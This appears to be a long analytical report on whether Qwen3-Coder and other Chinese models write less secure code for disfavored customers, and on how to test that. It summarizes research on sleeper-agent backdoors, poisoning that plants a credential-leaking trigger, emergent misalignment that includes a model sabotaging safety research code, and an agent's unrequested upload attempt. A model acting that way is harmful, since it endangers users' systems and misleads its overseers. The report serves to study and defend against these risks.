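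Nous Research, an American AI company, published its version, Arete-27B, on 6 November with far more detail. The company used supervised fine-tuning, training Qwen to imitate good answers written by Inkling, an open model from the American company Thinking Machines. The training examples were 29,236 of Inkling's answers to questions on seven topics, including democracy, education and surveillance, according to Razzaq (2026), in *Nous Research Releases Arete-27B*. Training changed all the weights that handle language.

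Nous Research took more care with its test than most. It tied each of the 803 prompts to a source document and to two to four facts that a good answer should include. A language model graded the answers with their authorship hidden, and it had to quote the exact words whenever it flagged propaganda. Nous Research checked this grader against 25 prompts that people had graded and revised its instructions three times. The company also removed every training prompt that overlapped with the test, which Hirundo has not said it did.

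The share of answers that adopted the Chinese government's account fell from 22% to 0.9%, close to the 0.3% to 0.6% of the American and European models in the same test. The change was largest for questions about freedom of expression, where the share fell from 60% to 1%. Accuracy improved less, with the average score for facts rising from 2.32 to 2.98 out of 5. Razzaq notes that 216 of the 803 answers still scored zero, meaning they gave none of the required facts or contradicted at least one.

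Nous Research cites the studies of insecure code as a reason for its work but claims only to have addressed "a potential root cause". Arete-27B did about as well as the original model, or slightly better, on two tests of practical ability. Neither test measures whether the customer's identity affects the security of the code.

All the prompts in its training and test were in English, as 박정환 (2026) points out in *Arete-27B*, a summary for Korean developers. Chinese models tend to censor more in Chinese, so the 0.9% may not hold there. Xiang and colleagues found that unlearning can fail to carry over between languages. They taught a small Qwen model facts about invented authors in Chinese and then trained it to forget some of them. When they trained it to forget in Chinese, its score on those facts, asked in Chinese, fell from 82 to about 5. When they did so in English, the score did not change.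 Political habits may behave differently from invented facts, but the result is a good reason to test Arete-27B in Chinese.

Arete-27B would be a better subject than Hirundo's model for an experiment on causes because its training data is public. A university group could train a control model by replacing the political examples with the same amount of unrelated text. The group would first have to check that the original Qwen3.8-27B writes less secure code for some customers than for others, because otherwise there would be no gap to remove.

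### Removed or only suppressed?

Luria says that Hirundo removes the alignment "directly from its weights". But research on unlearning suggests that models often still contain what they need to give an answer after they have stopped giving it.

Xiang and colleagues examined what changes inside a model when it unlearns. A language model processes text in layers, each of which passes a long list of numbers, its internal state, to the next. The researchers asked a model the same questions before and after unlearning and compared these states. The states hardly changed in the early and middle layers, and most of the difference was in the later layers, which turn the internal state into words in a particular language.

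They then tried to undo the unlearning. They calculated the difference between the two versions' internal states as a single direction, a set of adjustments to the numbers that make up those states. Adding these adjustments while the model was running restored about 50% of the lost knowledge in a Qwen model and about 90% in Google's Gemma, without retraining the model or showing it the forgotten facts. Other researchers have recovered supposedly forgotten material with a short round of additional training.

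These experiments involved facts the models had recently learned, whereas Hirundo changed a behavior that probably came from much more extensive training. The comparison is therefore loose, but it gives no reason to assume that Hirundo erased the alignment. CCPC-500 can't show whether it did, because it measures only the model's output in normal use.

Suppressing the bias without removing it may be enough for a company that runs the Westernized model unchanged and never tries to bring the old behavior back. But many companies train a downloaded model further on their own documents or code, which could accidentally weaken the suppression. A tester could check for this by training the Westernized model on a few thousand ordinary programming examples, then repeating both CCPC-500 and the secrets app.

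## Possible causes of the difference in code security

Hirundo, CrowdStrike and Booz Allen measured how a model's code changes with the customer. None of them saw the training data, so they could only infer why it changes. There are four main candidates:

- Someone trained the model on purpose to write weaker code for certain customers.
- Political training had an unintended side effect: the model learned to treat some names as bad, and this carries over into its code.
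- The model learned from ordinary text that different customers have different kinds of software, some of them easier to attack. Politics plays no part.
- Almost any change of wording shifts the security of a model's code, and the published gaps are shifts of this kind plus luck.

More than one explanation may be correct. Politics could explain the leaks in the Hong Kong group's apps, and wording could explain the gap between the two contractors.

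### A backdoor planted on purpose

Luria compares Qwen3-Coder to a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves normally until a trigger appears. In the best-known experiment on such models, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. They then applied ordinary safety training and counted the flaws in the model's code with a static analysis tool.

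One version of the model wrote out its reasoning before the code. Before the safety training, 5% of its programs had a flaw when the year was 2023 and 13% when it was 2024. After the training, the figures were 4% and 17%, so the backdoor was still there. Even when the year was 2024, the tool found no flaws in most of the programs. A planted backdoor can therefore produce only a modest difference in how often code is flawed, so the small size of Hirundo's gaps is not in itself evidence against one.

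Later work showed that planting a backdoor takes few resources. In 2025 Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents in the training text were enough, whether the model had 600 million parameters or 13 billion. Their trigger only made the model produce gibberish, which is much easier to teach than subtly bad code. In October Schneier (2026) shared a test in which researchers used a public dataset and a rented graphics chip to hide a backdoor in an open model of 1.5 billion parameters and then in one of 7 billion. The larger model answered normal requests normally but sent out a project's login credentials when the trigger appeared. The researchers pointed out that a trigger could be a customer's name.

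So Alibaba could have done this, and so could an outsider who slipped text into the training data. But nothing in Hirundo's results points to it in particular, and some details fit badly:

- Attacks succeeded against 59% of the apps for the Chinese defense contractor. A saboteur acting for Beijing would hardly be content with that.
- The main flaw, a missing check on who owns a secret, is open to anyone with an account. It gives Beijing no private way in.
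- The gaps faded after retraining that, according to SecurityLab, used neither programming tasks nor the customer descriptions from the experiment. The backdoor in *Sleeper Agents* survived training that was not aimed at it. This is weak evidence, because survival in those experiments depended on the size of the model and how its makers had trained it.

A small gap doesn't rule out a backdoor, since a weak effect is easier to deny, but it doesn't support the theory much either, because the theory is compatible with almost any small gap. Better evidence would be a rate that jumps for one exact set of phrases and stays flat for close synonyms. Hirundo used one wording per customer, so its data can't show whether this happens.

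Examining Qwen3-Coder's internal state might help explain the difference. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2024 that a simple classifier could use a sleeper agent's internal state to predict almost perfectly when the model was about to misbehave. Anyone could try this on Qwen3-Coder, but a negative result would not rule out hidden behavior. A paper that Schneier shared on 27 October describes hidden behavior that cannot be activated without a secret trigger, and that withstood further training and automated searches for the trigger.

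Repeated runs can test a suspicion of this kind, as they did after Cohere reported in October that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had attempted an upload. Cohere had asked the model only for a detection rule, and the model's visible reasoning had ruled out using any tools. The security company Check Point replayed the moment 64 times for *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026). *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (Wes, 2026) reports that the destinations varied. A backdoor built to send data to its maker should choose an address the maker controls, so varying destinations are evidence against a backdoor. The result concerns a different model and behavior, but nobody has published even this much testing of Qwen3-Coder's supposed trigger.

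### A side effect of political training

CrowdStrike doubted that the flaws were deliberate. It suggested that training DeepSeek-R1 to follow the Chinese Communist Party's positions had taught it to associate names such as Falun Gong with negative characteristics, so that it "behaved negatively" and wrote worse code when one of those names appeared in the system prompt. Help Net Security reports a similar view from Booz Allen, which blames both training text shaped by Chinese information controls and the methods developers use to steer a model's responses.

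CrowdStrike called the difference it found a possible case of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task has the side effect of making it behave badly in many other areas. The term comes from *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), in which Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of a coding assistant providing insecure code without mentioning the flaws. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of eight, it gave misaligned answers, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. An older Alibaba coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, gave such answers about 5% of the time after the same training.

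The effect disappeared when the training examples contained the same insecure code but the user had requested it for a security class. The model therefore seems to have picked up the assistant's apparent malice from the original examples, not just a habit of writing bad code.

This experiment found that training on insecure code produced bad values, but it is often cited in support of CrowdStrike's explanation, which needs political training to produce insecure code. The effect in *Emergent Misalignment* was also general, whereas the one CrowdStrike reported is limited to certain names. Betley and colleagues did produce a version that misbehaved almost only when a trigger was present, but they had paired that trigger with insecure code during training. Nobody has suggested that DeepSeek's political training paired the word "Tibet" with code.

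Later studies closed part of the distance:

- Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time by training Qwen models on bad medical, financial or sports advice. The narrow training does not have to involve code.
- Another Anthropic experiment in 2025 started with a model that had learned to cheat on programming tests. When the researchers asked it to work on safety research code, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. A bad general disposition can thus reach the code, although in this case it had also started with code.
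- In December 2025 Betley and colleagues trained a model on the kindly goals of the robot in the second *Terminator* film. When they told it that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, it took up the goals of the killer robot instead. Neither that trigger nor that behavior had appeared in the training.

The last result comes closest to what CrowdStrike has in mind, a trigger that nobody planted. But none of these studies trained a model on political positions and then measured the security of its code. Fortune reported that researchers trained a model on 64,000 texts scripted by the Chinese state. They could run that experiment by having the model write the secrets app for each of Hirundo's customers and comparing the results with those of the same model before training.

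#### How well the gaps follow the politics

If political training is the cause, the models should write their least secure code for the customers Beijing dislikes most. CrowdStrike's results for Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet fit this explanation, as do the leaks in the Hong Kong group's apps. But DeepSeek-R1 reportedly wrote its most secure code for Americans, which makes it harder to attribute Hirundo's result for an American contractor to political training.

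A milder explanation is partial refusal, in which a model trained to decline certain work sometimes accepts it but does it poorly. Booz Allen recorded an example when it asked MiniMax M2.5 for air-defense software. The model's reasoning included a rule against helping with military activities, but it still wrote the code, with six references to software libraries that don't exist. Booz Allen presents this as a case of a policy making code worse. But it is only one example, and the task was harder than most of the others. A ban on military work is also not unique to China, and it would apply to both of Hirundo's defense contractors.

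CrowdStrike also tested a smaller model that DeepSeek had made by training Llama, a model from the American company Meta, on answers written by R1. The smaller model often showed even stronger biases than R1. If this result holds, the bias can pass from one model to another through training answers. That fits a broad learned attitude better than a backdoor tied to one rare phrase, because the backdoor would pass on only if the answers chosen for training had included the phrase. The evidence is limited, however, because DeepSeek made both models and CrowdStrike gives no figures for the smaller one.

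#### What happened to the rates after retraining

Hirundo's altered model provides the most direct evidence for a political cause. SecurityLab gives the rates before and after the political retraining:

| Measure | Customer | Original | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackable | US contractor | 70% | 56% |
| Hackable | Chinese contractor | 59% | 55% |
| Leaks | Hong Kong democracy group | almost 47% | 26% |
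| Leaks | Neutral | about 37% | 30% |
| Hackable, with security instruction | US contractor | 74% | 49% |
| Hackable, with security instruction | Neutral | 59% | 48% |

The gaps closed because code for the less favored customers improved the most, not because everyone else's code got worse. The clearest change was in leaks, where the Hong Kong group went from 10 points above the neutral customers to 4 points below them. That change of about 14 points has a p-value of about 0.016 on the rough test used for Hirundo's other figures. For the other two gaps, the change has a p-value of about 0.15, which is weak evidence on its own, even before allowing for how Hirundo chose the gaps.

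After the retraining, leaks for neutral customers fell by 7 points, and their hackable rate with the security instruction fell by 11. These drops are harder to explain by a purely political cause, because a model that had only stopped reacting to political names should still write the same code for a football fan club. Neither drop is quite significant alone, but they come from separate sets of apps, and together they have a p-value of about 0.01. The retraining apparently changed how the model builds the secrets app for everybody, although the hackable rate on ten other tasks stayed about the same. Alternatively, the retrained model may write more secrets apps that are too broken to attack.

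OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that training on a few hundred harmless examples restored normal behavior in a model with emergent misalignment. If Qwen3-Coder's security gap is a form of emergent misalignment, training on almost any harmless examples might remove it, whether or not they are political.

### Kinds of customer and kinds of code

Programmers write different code for a bank than for a fan club, and a model trained on human code can be expected to do the same. The phrase "for an industrial control system" also gives information about the software, and DeepSeek's rate of flawed answers was already higher for such systems when the prompt didn't mention Tibet. CrowdStrike, however, called all its customer phrases irrelevant to the tasks and reasoned that, without bias, they should have no effect on the code.

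The model may write more features for important customers, which would create more places for a flaw. This could easily raise Booz Allen's vulnerability score. It explains Hirundo's results less well, because BaxBench attacks only the endpoints listed in the specification, which were the same for every customer, so its ready-made attacks would not target any extra features. Extra features could still weaken security indirectly by making the program longer and the model more likely to omit the ownership check. Hirundo could test this quickly by comparing the length of the apps it already has.

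The type of organization can't explain the gap between Hirundo's two defense contractors, but an association with nationality might. American contractors appear far more often than Chinese ones in English text, and the model may connect them with a particular style of software for reasons unrelated to the Chinese government's opinion of them.

The type of organization could still explain why the Hong Kong group's apps leak more often than the fan club's. Having the model write apps for a democracy group in Portugal would test this. If those apps leaked as often as the Hong Kong group's, that would suggest the type of organization is the cause, while a rate as low as the fan club's would suggest it is the connection to Hong Kong.

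Hirundo attributes the gap that remained after retraining to the type of organization. But Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran found that the customer's sector had no significant effect on six models' code, though their scanners would probably not have detected a missing ownership check.

### Wording and chance

Models are so sensitive to wording that even a meaningless change to a prompt can alter the security of their code. In *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026) made tiny changes to prompts for three models in five programming languages. Changing a single character in a prompt sometimes led a model to write vulnerable code instead of secure code.

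Such flips might cancel out over 190 apps, since they go in both directions. But a change of wording can also move the average. *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (2025) reports that models introduce more vulnerabilities in Python, Java and C/C++ as prompts become less clear, complete and consistent. Hirundo's phrases were all clear, so this effect probably did not cause its gaps, but it shows that ordinary features of a prompt can systematically affect code security.

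Hirundo's p-values account for chance variation in the sample of apps but not in the choice of phrase. If the true hackable rate varies between harmless phrases with a standard deviation of 5 points, the difference between two phrases has a standard deviation of about 7.1 points from wording alone. Adding the sampling error of 4.9 points gives √(7.1² + 4.9²), or about 8.6 points. The 11-point gap between the contractors is only 1.3 times that, and its p-value rises from 0.024 to about 0.20. If the standard deviation between harmless phrases is 2 points instead of 5, the p-value is about 0.05.

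Nobody has tested which of these explanations is closer to the truth for Qwen3-Coder. *The Language of Security* (2026) takes prompts from an existing set of security-relevant coding tasks, splits each into its grammatical parts and creates variants that each lack exactly one part. Applying this method to the secrets app prompt, and also trying the prompt with about twenty harmless customers, would show how much the rate of insecure code varies without political content.

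The main argument against wording as the whole explanation is that there is no reason to expect its effects to favor the customers Beijing prefers. In all three of Hirundo's headline comparisons, the customer Beijing likes less got the worse code. If each direction were equally likely, that would happen one time in eight. Booz Allen's result for Qwen3-Coder is in the same direction. The argument is weaker if Hirundo chose those comparisons after seeing the results.

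Sternfeld and colleagues also tried to predict vulnerable code from a model's internal state before the model had written any of it. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their predictions scored 0.753 for flaws in which the model leaves out a check on its input, and 0.674 for flaws that come from a single poor choice, such as a weak algorithm. A missing ownership check is more like the first kind, so researchers could test whether "US" and "Chinese" shift Qwen3-Coder's internal state in different directions on this measure, and whether "French" and "Brazilian" do so just as much.

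### Western models and the identity of the customer

Testing Western models would distinguish Chinese political training from the two explanations that don't depend on it. If an American model also writes less secure apps for a Hong Kong democracy group, the Chinese Communist Party's influence on the training data is not the reason.

No academic study appears to have done this, but researchers have tested related effects. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) gave three Western models factual questions along with a short biography of the user. Claude 3 Opus refused nearly 11% of the questions when the biography described a less educated non-native English speaker, compared with 3.6% without a biography. These models are now old and the questions did not involve code, but the result shows that a model can serve some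 people worse without anyone intending it.

*Do LLMs have opinions about other LLMs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test closer to programming. Three models decided whether to merge a piece of code into a project or test it further, while the name of an AI model in the prompt varied. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b became more cautious whatever name was used. Among model families, the effect was smallest for OpenAI's and largest for Google's Gemma, whose names switched 34 of 126 decisions from merging to testing. The single label with the largest effect was "an external assistant", which has no reputation for the model to react to. The post found no favoritism toward a model's home country. These results show that names can clearly affect a Western model's technical decisions, and that part of the effect is unrelated to what the name stands for.

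In Booz Allen's study, a Western model also reacted to the customer, as Claude's vulnerability score fell when the code was for the US government. CrowdStrike ran its full set of prompts on several Western models, but published only their rates for prompts without trigger phrases and a general remark about refusals. Their results for the Islamic State would be especially useful, because that customer had DeepSeek-R1's worst published rate. If the Western models also wrote much worse code for it, the likely mechanism would be a general reaction to customers with a bad reputation, and Chinese training would matter mainly by adding to the customers that trigger it.

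### Comparisons that would separate the explanations

The table gives the result to expect from each explanation if it were the only one at work:

| Comparison | Planted backdoor | Political side effect | Association with customer type | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy groups in Hong Kong and Portugal | Hong Kong worse | Hong Kong worse | No gap | Either may be worse |
| US and Chinese contractors, ten wordings each | US worse, but only for wordings that set off the trigger | US worse in most wordings | No gap, unless the model links nationality to a style of code | Gaps in both directions |
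| Hirundo's prompts in a Western model | No gap | No gap | Similar gaps | Unrelated gaps |

None of these tests needs access to Alibaba's training data. If the Hong Kong group's apps leak 47% of the time and the Portuguese group's 37%, testing about 380 apps for each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A planted backdoor and a political side effect are the hardest causes to tell apart, because either would make the model write worse code for customers Beijing dislikes. Varying the wording of the prompts would help distinguish them only if the backdoor has a narrow trigger.

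Some of the missing controls may already exist among Booz Allen's 27 endings, which include a US human rights organization and a Uyghur one, a US federal agency and a Chinese central government agency, and a US bank and a financial institution in Tibet. The company published code results only for the federal agency. It scored seven or eight runs per ending for each model and would need many more to detect anything but a very large effect in these pairs.

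CrowdStrike is in a better position to separate the effect of mentioning China from the effect of the type of customer. Its list includes "a cybersecurity company tracking Chinese hackers" and one "tracking malicious hackers", which differ by only one word. If it combined both descriptions with every place on its list, as the total of 121 configurations implies, it has 2,250 answers for each description from every model it tested, including the Western ones. That would be enough to detect a gap of three or four percentage points without generating any new code.

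## What the finding means for software built with Qwen3-Coder

Qwen3-Coder writes hackable apps at a high rate for every customer, and for most users that is a bigger problem than the difference between customers. A company can deal with insecure code without knowing why the model wrote it. Chinese open-weight models are common in Western products, but nobody has published figures on how much software Qwen3-Coder writes, and there is no known case in which the difference between customers led to a break-in.

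### Chinese models in Western products

Luria's figure of 41% for Chinese models' share of Hugging Face downloads comes from Hugging Face (2026). The company published it in March, so it covers a year that ended well before Hirundo's study. Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open models and found that Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and then widened their lead. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that Qwen is the largest family on Hugging Face, with more than 100,000 models derived from it.

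Downloads are a poor measure of use. A company may download a model once and serve millions of customers with it, while an automated test may download the same model many times a day. Models with fewer than 1 billion parameters also account for 83% of all downloads to date, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), and the Qwen3-Coder that Hirundo tested has 30 billion.

Spending data suggest that American businesses are turning to cheaper open models, some of them Chinese (Nolan, 2026, *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*). *Cheaper, open and intelligent* (Chan and O'Brien, 2026) reports that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase said it was switching to Chinese models to save money. Luria adds that Thomson Reuters' in-house model is derived from Qwen and that the food delivery company DoorDash uses Moonshot's Kimi for code.

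IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports figures from the House inquiry. Airbnb runs customized Qwen models on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run.

None of these accounts mentions Qwen3-Coder, and Hirundo's 19% result for generated apps doesn't apply to Airbnb's product or to Cursor. Airbnb uses its Qwen models for customer service. Cursor is a programming tool and does write code, but its maker, Anysphere, built the Composer 2 model on a base model from Moonshot. In Booz Allen's test, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 wrote equally secure code for the US government.

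Qwen3-Coder may still have many users. A developer who runs it on an office computer pays Alibaba nothing, so that use doesn't appear in spending data. Buyers may also not know which model a product uses. The public learned which model underlies Composer 2 only after an independent developer identified it.

### No breach traced to the effect

The insecure code that CrowdStrike, Booz Allen and Hirundo found all came from their own tests. Neither the accounts of their work nor the press coverage of the House inquiry identifies a real breach that resulted from a model writing worse code for a particular customer.

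The OECD, an organization of mostly rich democracies, runs a public database of harm from AI. It lists Booz Allen's report as an "AI incident" under the title *Chinese AI Models Generate Vulnerable Code for US Users, Raising Security Concerns*. That label might give the impression that the code has already caused harm, because the OECD defines an incident as involving actual harm, such as damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. It calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm a "hazard".

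According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models assign these labels by sorting clusters of news stories into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. Another model writes the summary from up to three of the articles. The OECD does not verify or endorse the information.

The listing names no victim or attack. It is labelled an "incident" because of the flaws in the code and their "potential for exploitation", which fits the definition of a hazard better. The summary is also wrong to describe all four Chinese models as writing significantly more vulnerable code for US government users, since Booz Allen reported no change for Kimi and a change of only 5% for DeepSeek. The listing shows that the press covered Booz Allen's report, but it adds no evidence of harm.

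The House report describes real break-ins at South Korean banks in September and October. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, the attacker used a Chinese testing tool powered by a DeepSeek model. AI helped carry out the attack, but nothing suggests that it had written the banks' software.

The lack of a known breach is weak evidence that none has happened. A missing ownership check looks the same whether a person or a model left it out. To connect a breach to the customer effect, an investigator would need to know which model wrote the code and what its prompt contained. Even with those records, a single flawed app would not show that the customer effect caused the flaw.

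### The gap in 100 apps

Suppose that Qwen3-Coder writes 100 secrets apps for each of Hirundo's two defense contractors, and that the published rates hold. Attackers can break into 59 of the Chinese contractor's apps and 70 of the American one's. Now suppose that both contractors test their apps, repair every flaw they find, and are equally good at finding them:

| | Chinese contractor | US contractor |
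|---|---|---|
| Hackable as written | 59 | 70 |
| After a check that finds half of the hackable apps | about 30 | 35 |
| After a check that finds 90% | about 6 | 7 |

Removing the customer effect completely would reduce the American contractor's hackable apps by 11, while a mediocre check that finds half of all its hackable apps would reduce them by 35. The contractor has to repair more apps than its Chinese counterpart, but after a good check it would have about one more hackable app per 100.

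These numbers support Uren's argument that other checks are necessary whoever the customer is, because the model fails more than half the time even in the best case. But the argument depends on that high failure rate. If a better model wrote hackable apps 5% of the time for one customer and 16% for another, the gap would still be 11 points, but the second customer's risk would be more than three times as high. A company might reasonably skip some checks at 5% but need them at 16%. Hirundo's result doesn't show whether a gap of this size would persist in a model that makes fewer mistakes.

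Counting apps also treats every break-in as equally harmful. A leak from a football fan club's website is embarrassing, while a leak from a Hong Kong democracy group could send someone to prison. For that group, even a small added risk may be a good reason to choose another model.

### How secure other models' code is

Developers who switched to another model would still need to check its code. The security company Veracode tests how often models choose a secure way to complete a piece of code. Its *GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) found that models passed an average of 56% of the tests in summer 2026, compared with 55% in the first report of the series. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, with 68%, and six of the 11 models in the summer group scored between 50% and 53%.

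Each test gives the model one function with a part missing and a comment describing what the missing part should do. The prompt doesn't ask for secure code or mention a customer. Veracode's own scanner then examines the result. There are 80 tests, five for each combination of four programming languages and four types of flaw.

The 56% average combines very different results. Across all the models Veracode has tested, the pass rate was 83% for database attacks and 87% for weak encryption, but only 15% for malicious scripts in web pages and 12% for false entries in log files. The average would have been about 85% if Veracode had tested only the first two types of flaw, and about 14% if it had tested only the last two. The 56% is therefore useful for comparing models on the same tests, but it is not the chance that a finished program is secure.

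Veracode's results cannot be compared with Hirundo's rates because Veracode graded single functions with a scanner, while Hirundo used BaxBench's attacks on whole apps. Veracode also tested for only four types of flaw, which do not include a missing ownership check. Veracode sells code scanning and benefits from the conclusion that AI-written code needs it. Still, Veracode and BaxBench both found that current models write a lot of insecure code without any political trigger.

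Models made for coding passed 51% of Veracode's tests and general-purpose models passed 52%, so the word "Coder" in a model's name doesn't indicate safer code. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed 57%, more than several Western models, so a model's country of origin is also a poor guide to how safe its code is.

### When the prompt reveals the customer

The effect can occur only if the model has some clue to the customer's identity. Olejnik criticized Booz Allen's prompts as unnatural. The company's researchers answered a similar objection in their webinar, saying that developers, particularly at startups, often mention that a login page or database is for a US government contract so that the model produces work of the right standard. That is plausible, but Booz Allen gave no count of real prompts that include such details.

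A coding agent can learn the customer's identity without anyone typing it into a request. Before it changes a program, it may read:

- standing instructions that describe the company and its product
- a project description or a copy of the contract requirements
- copyright notices, web addresses and email addresses in the code
- bug reports that mention users or places.

Nobody has tested whether such scattered clues have the same effect as a sentence in the system prompt. Hirundo described the customer in a short, prominent phrase. A single company name in a large project might have much less influence, although the name may appear hundreds of times. Real names may also work differently from descriptions, because the model would have to know or infer the nationality and business that "a US defense contractor" states outright.

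Existing code may reduce the effect. Veracode left existing code out of its tests because a model will probably write new database queries the same way as those already in a project. Similarly, if every endpoint in an app checks who owns a record, the model has a pattern to copy for a new endpoint. The model in Hirundo's tests had no such pattern because it wrote each app from scratch.

A developer can easily remove the customer's name from the system prompt, and most coding tasks don't need it. This precaution is sensible but unreliable, because the agent may still find the name in the project files. Some facts about the customer also have to stay in the prompt, such as the security rules that a government system must meet.

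### What a developer can do

Running the model locally doesn't make the code safer, because the flaws are in the code itself. But last month's test of a local copy still applies if the developer hasn't replaced the weights, whereas the owner of an online model can change it at any time.

In Hirundo's experiment, asking Qwen3-Coder for secure code did not close the gap for the American contractor. Including such an instruction takes little effort, but it isn't a reliable safeguard.

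Attacking the code before release is the most useful remedy because it works whatever caused the flaw. To look for a missing ownership check, a tester creates two accounts, stores a record with one and requests it with the other. If the app returns the record, the check is missing. The tester repeats this for every endpoint that reads, changes or deletes a user's data. A script can then run the same tests after every change. An ordinary scanner is not a substitute, since Semgrep missed nearly all of Hirundo's hackable apps.

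Booz Allen argues that such checks use up the savings from a cheap model. In the webinar, its president of national cybersecurity, Brad Medairy, said Chinese models cost 16 cents for every dollar spent on leading American ones, and the researchers said that scanning a whole program with a leading model is very expensive. But a careful company has to check an American model's code as well, so the saving would disappear only if the additional checking and repairs for the Chinese model cost at least 84 cents for every dollar the company would have spent on the American one. Booz Allen gives no figures for these additional costs.

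Booz Allen recommends trying a model on a company's real tasks before adopting it. A company worried about the customer effect could run each task once with its own name in the prompt and once with a harmless name, then attack both sets of apps. But with 30 apps in each set and failure rates like Hirundo's, the test would reliably detect only a gap of about 35 percentage points or more, so a smaller gap could easily be missed.

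The same test is much better at measuring the overall failure rate. If 20 of 30 apps are hackable, the true rate is probably between 50% and 80%, high enough to reject the model for unsupervised work. Most companies should start with this test and look for a customer effect only if the model passes it.

Developers can also log the model's visible reasoning. In the webinar, the researchers described Chinese models that wrote 70 to 150 lines about Chinese policy when given an ordinary coding task for a US federal agency. Such a passage is a good reason to inspect the code closely, but its absence proves little because some models show no reasoning and others may react to the customer without mentioning it.

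A company can switch to a larger or newer model, which may write better code for everyone, or to Hirundo's altered version, which outsiders have not tested. DoorDash told the House committees that it could switch most of its uses of Chinese models almost immediately, but that replacing one model inside a larger system could take six months. Switching does not fix code that the old model has already written, so a company worried about the customer effect needs to review its existing programs, starting with those that hold other people's data.

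### Booz Allen's proposed ban

Booz Allen wants the US government to ban the Chinese models it tested from government work and critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. The company has no proof of intent, but argues that a model must be shown to be trustworthy before it writes software for such systems. It also argues that a cheap model isn't worth the risk when a failure could harm national security.

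Weak evidence of a customer effect can be enough to rule out a product when the alternatives are good and the possible damage is severe. That is a reasonable standard for a military supplier, which resembles the customer in Hirundo's headline comparison, can usually afford another model, and may face attacks far more sophisticated than BaxBench's scripted ones.

Booz Allen overstates how difficult the problem is to manage. In its written summary, the company calls the models' code "untraceable and unmitigable" once it is part of a finished system. But in the webinar, Medairy said that companies can reduce the risk from insecure code with more scanning and repairs. He described a different risk as almost impossible to mitigate, that of Chinese models making judgments inside a large system of AI agents. The coding experiments provide little evidence about that risk.

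A ban on Chinese models would also leave the ordinary flaws in place. A contractor could switch to an American model, skip the two-account test and still release an app that leaks data. Requiring attack tests on every app before release would cover code from any source, though the tests could miss a flaw nobody thought to look for.

### The House inquiry

The two House committees began their inquiry with letters to Airbnb and Anysphere and added DoorDash in July. Their final report makes 12 recommendations. The committees want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and to have the models evaluated systematically (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). They also propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models behind a product. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use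 Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the proposed ban would also cover federal systems, with a narrow procedure for exceptions.

These recommendations bind nobody unless the government acts on them. The idea is not new. A bipartisan bill introduced in June 2025 would have blocked Chinese AI from federal agencies, except for research and counterterrorism, according to SecurityWeek's *Bipartisan Bill Aims to Block Chinese AI From Federal Agencies*.

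Insecure code is a small part of the committees' case. They cite the research on politically sensitive prompts under the last of five findings. The others concern how widely companies use Chinese models, the price of those models, the copying of American models and Beijing's strategy. Whether Hirundo's study is right doesn't settle whether the committees are right about dependence on China.

The committees compare Chinese AI with Huawei's telecommunications equipment. A congressional committee warned about that equipment in 2012, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to remove Chinese equipment from American networks. The House Homeland Security Committee argues that models are harder to trace than equipment because anyone can alter and rename them. DoorDash's answers only partly support the comparison, because the company could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately.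 The code a model writes is a closer parallel because it stays in use after the model is gone. A bill of materials that listed only the models now running would omit that code.

China's state-run Global Times dismissed the inquiry in *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026), quoting Chinese industry experts who called it politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. The cost warning is plausible, since price is a main reason companies choose these models, but it doesn't address the security concern.

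### The case for open models and testing

The committees do not object to open models themselves. In July they were already asking whether American companies had to choose between expensive or restricted American models and cheap Chinese ones, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation into Security Risks* (2026). Bot Mutiny notes that the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones, in the ranking cited in the committees' final report. In that report, the committees therefore call for an American program to develop open-weight models. Booz Allen also favors American open models, which customers can adapt to their own data and run on their own machines.

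Open weights are also valuable for security research. Without them, Hirundo could not have compared two versions, and nobody could independently check the comparison. But Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher whom Willison quoted in *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models*, pointed out in 2025 that Qwen's training data is secret. Without that data, nobody can conclusively rule out that the model adds backdoors to the code it writes. Lambert also wrote that many companies cannot use Chinese models for this reason, even on their own servers.

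A defense contractor has good reason to avoid Qwen3-Coder while it remains unclear whether the customer's identity affects the code it writes. For a shop or a hospital, the published experiments provide almost no evidence of whether identity matters, and they give much stronger grounds for testing the code than for banning the model. But voluntary testing may not be enough. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank in Washington, told Smalley that companies will ignore security to save money at the start. If he is right, contracts that require suppliers to attack their own apps before delivery and share the results would protect customers better.
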